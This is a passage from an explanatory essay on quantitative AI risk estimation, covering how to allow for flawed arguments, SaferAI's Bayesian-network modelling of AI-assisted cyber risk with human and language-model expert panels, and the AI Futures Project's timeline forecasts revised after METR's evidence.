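The Trump example is weak evidence because Yudkowsky chose it in hindsight, when Trump had already become the favourite, and people rarely remember low forecasts for candidates who then lost. To find out whether forecasts made by multiplying probabilities are usually too low, researchers would have to collect many of them before the outcomes were known.

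So the fallacy is best used as a list of things to check, not as a reason to raise every product by some standard amount. For example, someone using Carlsmith's estimate could check whether he gave the fifth step 40% on the assumption that AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. His comments on that step suggest that he did try to imagine this, since he writes that things would be "looking dire" by then.

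### Allowing for a flawed argument

A calculated risk can also be wrong because the whole argument behind it is wrong. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, the result is really the probability given that the argument is sound. The theory may be mistaken, the model may not fit the situation, or somebody may have made a slip in the arithmetic. If A stands for "the argument is sound", the law of total probability gives

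P(disaster) = P(A) × P(disaster | A) + P(not A) × P(disaster | not A).

Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that the argument behind it is flawed, in which case the risk would be 0.1%. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the calculated figure. Making the calculation more precise would not help, because the total would still be about one in a million even if the calculated risk were one in a trillion.

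Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Before it opened, some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth, and physicists estimated that the risk was very low. Ord and colleagues advise being suspicious of any estimate that is far smaller than the chance that the argument for it contains a mistake.

Adding a second argument can help more than refining the first. If two arguments each have an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the risk is 0.1% when both fail, the possibility of flaws adds only one in a billion to the total risk. But two calculations by the same physicists, or two answers from the same language model, will often share assumptions and fail together.

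The allowance matters less for larger risks. If Carlsmith's argument had a 10% chance of being flawed and the risk would then be 1%, his 5% would fall to about 4.7%. For the superforecasters, a 10% chance that the six steps are misleading, with an 8% risk in that case, would raise the much smaller product of 0.2% to 1%, the total they gave. There is no sign that they reasoned this way, but someone who did could reasonably give a direct estimate well above the product of the steps.

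P(disaster | not A), the probability of disaster if the calculation is wrong, is usually a guess because the calculation can't supply it. Someone who always fills in 0.1% will conclude that even a harmless product, such as a new kettle, has a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world. The figure has to come from outside the argument, for example from how often comparable activities have caused disasters, or from a direct estimate by someone who hasn't seen the calculation.

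### Language models as the panel of experts

People supplied the parts in all these cases. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has also used language models to supply them, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method.

SaferAI models the risk of a set of cyber attack scenarios in which attackers have no help from AI, then models how AI changes that risk. It divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, such as gaining access to a network and stealing data from it. It connects the quantities in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the probability of each item depends on the items that lead to it. A computer draws many random values from the estimates, so the output is a range of possible harm instead of a single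 number.

Suppose, to take a much simpler example with invented figures, that criminals attempt an attack 100 times a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $1 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 150 and the success rate to 15%, the expected harm rises to $22.5 million. Each figure rises by only half, but together they more than double the risk, much as small shifts did in Carlsmith's chain.

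The estimates come from a *Delphi process*, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes as repeated rounds of questions with anonymous feedback and controlled interaction between the experts. SaferAI ran one Delphi process with human experts and another with language models, each told to answer as a particular kind of expert. It measured current AI's ability by its scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of skill at security tasks. It then compared the human and simulated panels' estimates of how much AI raises the total risk, and the uncertainty in those estimates.

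Agreement between the panels on the total would be only partly reassuring, because they could reach the same total through different steps. If the humans think AI triples the number of attacks and leaves the success rate alone, while the models think it doubles the success rate and raises attacks by half, both will report that harm triples, but they would recommend different defences. Comparing the panels step by step is more informative, though even close agreement on each step wouldn't show that either panel is right.

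Simulated experts also probably share more of their mistakes than human ones, because a model answering as ten different people still has only one set of knowledge. If the errors of ten simulated experts have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their answers reduces the typical error by only about 5%, compared with 68% if the errors were independent. Close agreement among the answers may then make the estimate look much more certain than it is. *Scalable Delphi* cites a 2024 study by Mueller and colleagues in which models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and showed a positive bias.

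A model of this kind lets a user test which inputs matter. In the simple example, suppose the success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 18%, and the number of attempts anywhere from 110 to 400. Varying only the success rate gives an estimated harm of $18 million to $27 million, while varying only the number of attempts gives $16.5 million to $60 million, so further research should focus on the number of attempts. A direct estimate of $22.5 million, whether from a person or a language model, would not show which input to research.

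### A model and its authors' own judgement

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes the output of a model alongside its authors' own beliefs. The model simulates how quickly AI will improve and how much AI will speed up its own development. Some inputs come from data and the rest are the authors' guesses. Each author runs the model with their own inputs, then adjusts the result for anything they think the model leaves out.

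Eli Lifland has tended to forecast later dates than the model produces. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an earlier version gave a median of December 2028 for AI that codes better than the best humans, while Lifland said 2030. With his inputs, the new version gave a median of late 2030 for full automation of coding, which he moved to mid-2032. He did this mainly to allow for a flawed argument, since the model probably contained mistakes nobody had found. He was more confident in this adjustment because his previous one seemed to have been right.

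By contrast, Kokotajlo, now one of the project's authors, mostly deferred to the model, even though his intuition was that coding would be automated sooner than it predicted. He still gave his intuition some weight because it had served him well in the past.

By August 2026 the group also had a much simpler method with only three inputs, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their speed without it. He thought this gain doubled every five months and would have to reach 19, making programmers 20 times as fast, before AI could replace them. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If the gain doubles every 3.5 months instead, the date is November 2027. The forecasters' overall medians, which also drew on the full model, ranged from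 November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland. The model gave a 70% chance by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60% because the model seemed too confident.

Less than three months later, new evidence changed these forecasts sharply. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the model's probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

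An event with a 4% chance under the model can happen even if the model is sound, but it should still raise doubts about the model. Suppose that in August a forecaster had put a 20% chance on a serious flaw in the model, and a 30% chance on the speed-up if there was one. The overall chance of the speed-up would have been 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30% = 9.2%. Once it happened, the chance of a flaw would rise to 6/9.2, or 65%. Allowing for a flaw in advance therefore lets the forecaster adjust the original forecast and work out how much less to trust the model after a surprise.

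The group responded by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for a *superhuman AI researcher*, which can replace a company's best human researchers, is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group jointly judges that such a system will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This judgement is more cautious than the filtered model's median because it allows for a date ten months later. The group also warns that the model predicts slower progress if the simulations must also match the smaller speed-up estimated for May 2026.

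Lifland's adjustments for unknown mistakes had made his forecasts later, and the newest evidence moved them earlier, so an allowance for error can move a forecast in the wrong direction. But the explicit model made it possible to state in advance how unlikely a 1.7-fold speed-up was, and so to notice that something was wrong. A judgement made without a model that coding would be automated around 2030 would have been harder to test before then. The episode doesn't show that either models or judgement should generally be preferred.

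Separating the steps also makes it easier to see which step a piece of evidence bears on. One forecast gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. The forecast also needs a further step, from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that is superhuman at almost everything, and people who expect slower progress mostly doubt that step. They argue, for example, that AI companies would still have to collect data in other fields, which takes time. Someone could therefore accept METR's findings and raise the probability of the first step without changing the probability of the second.
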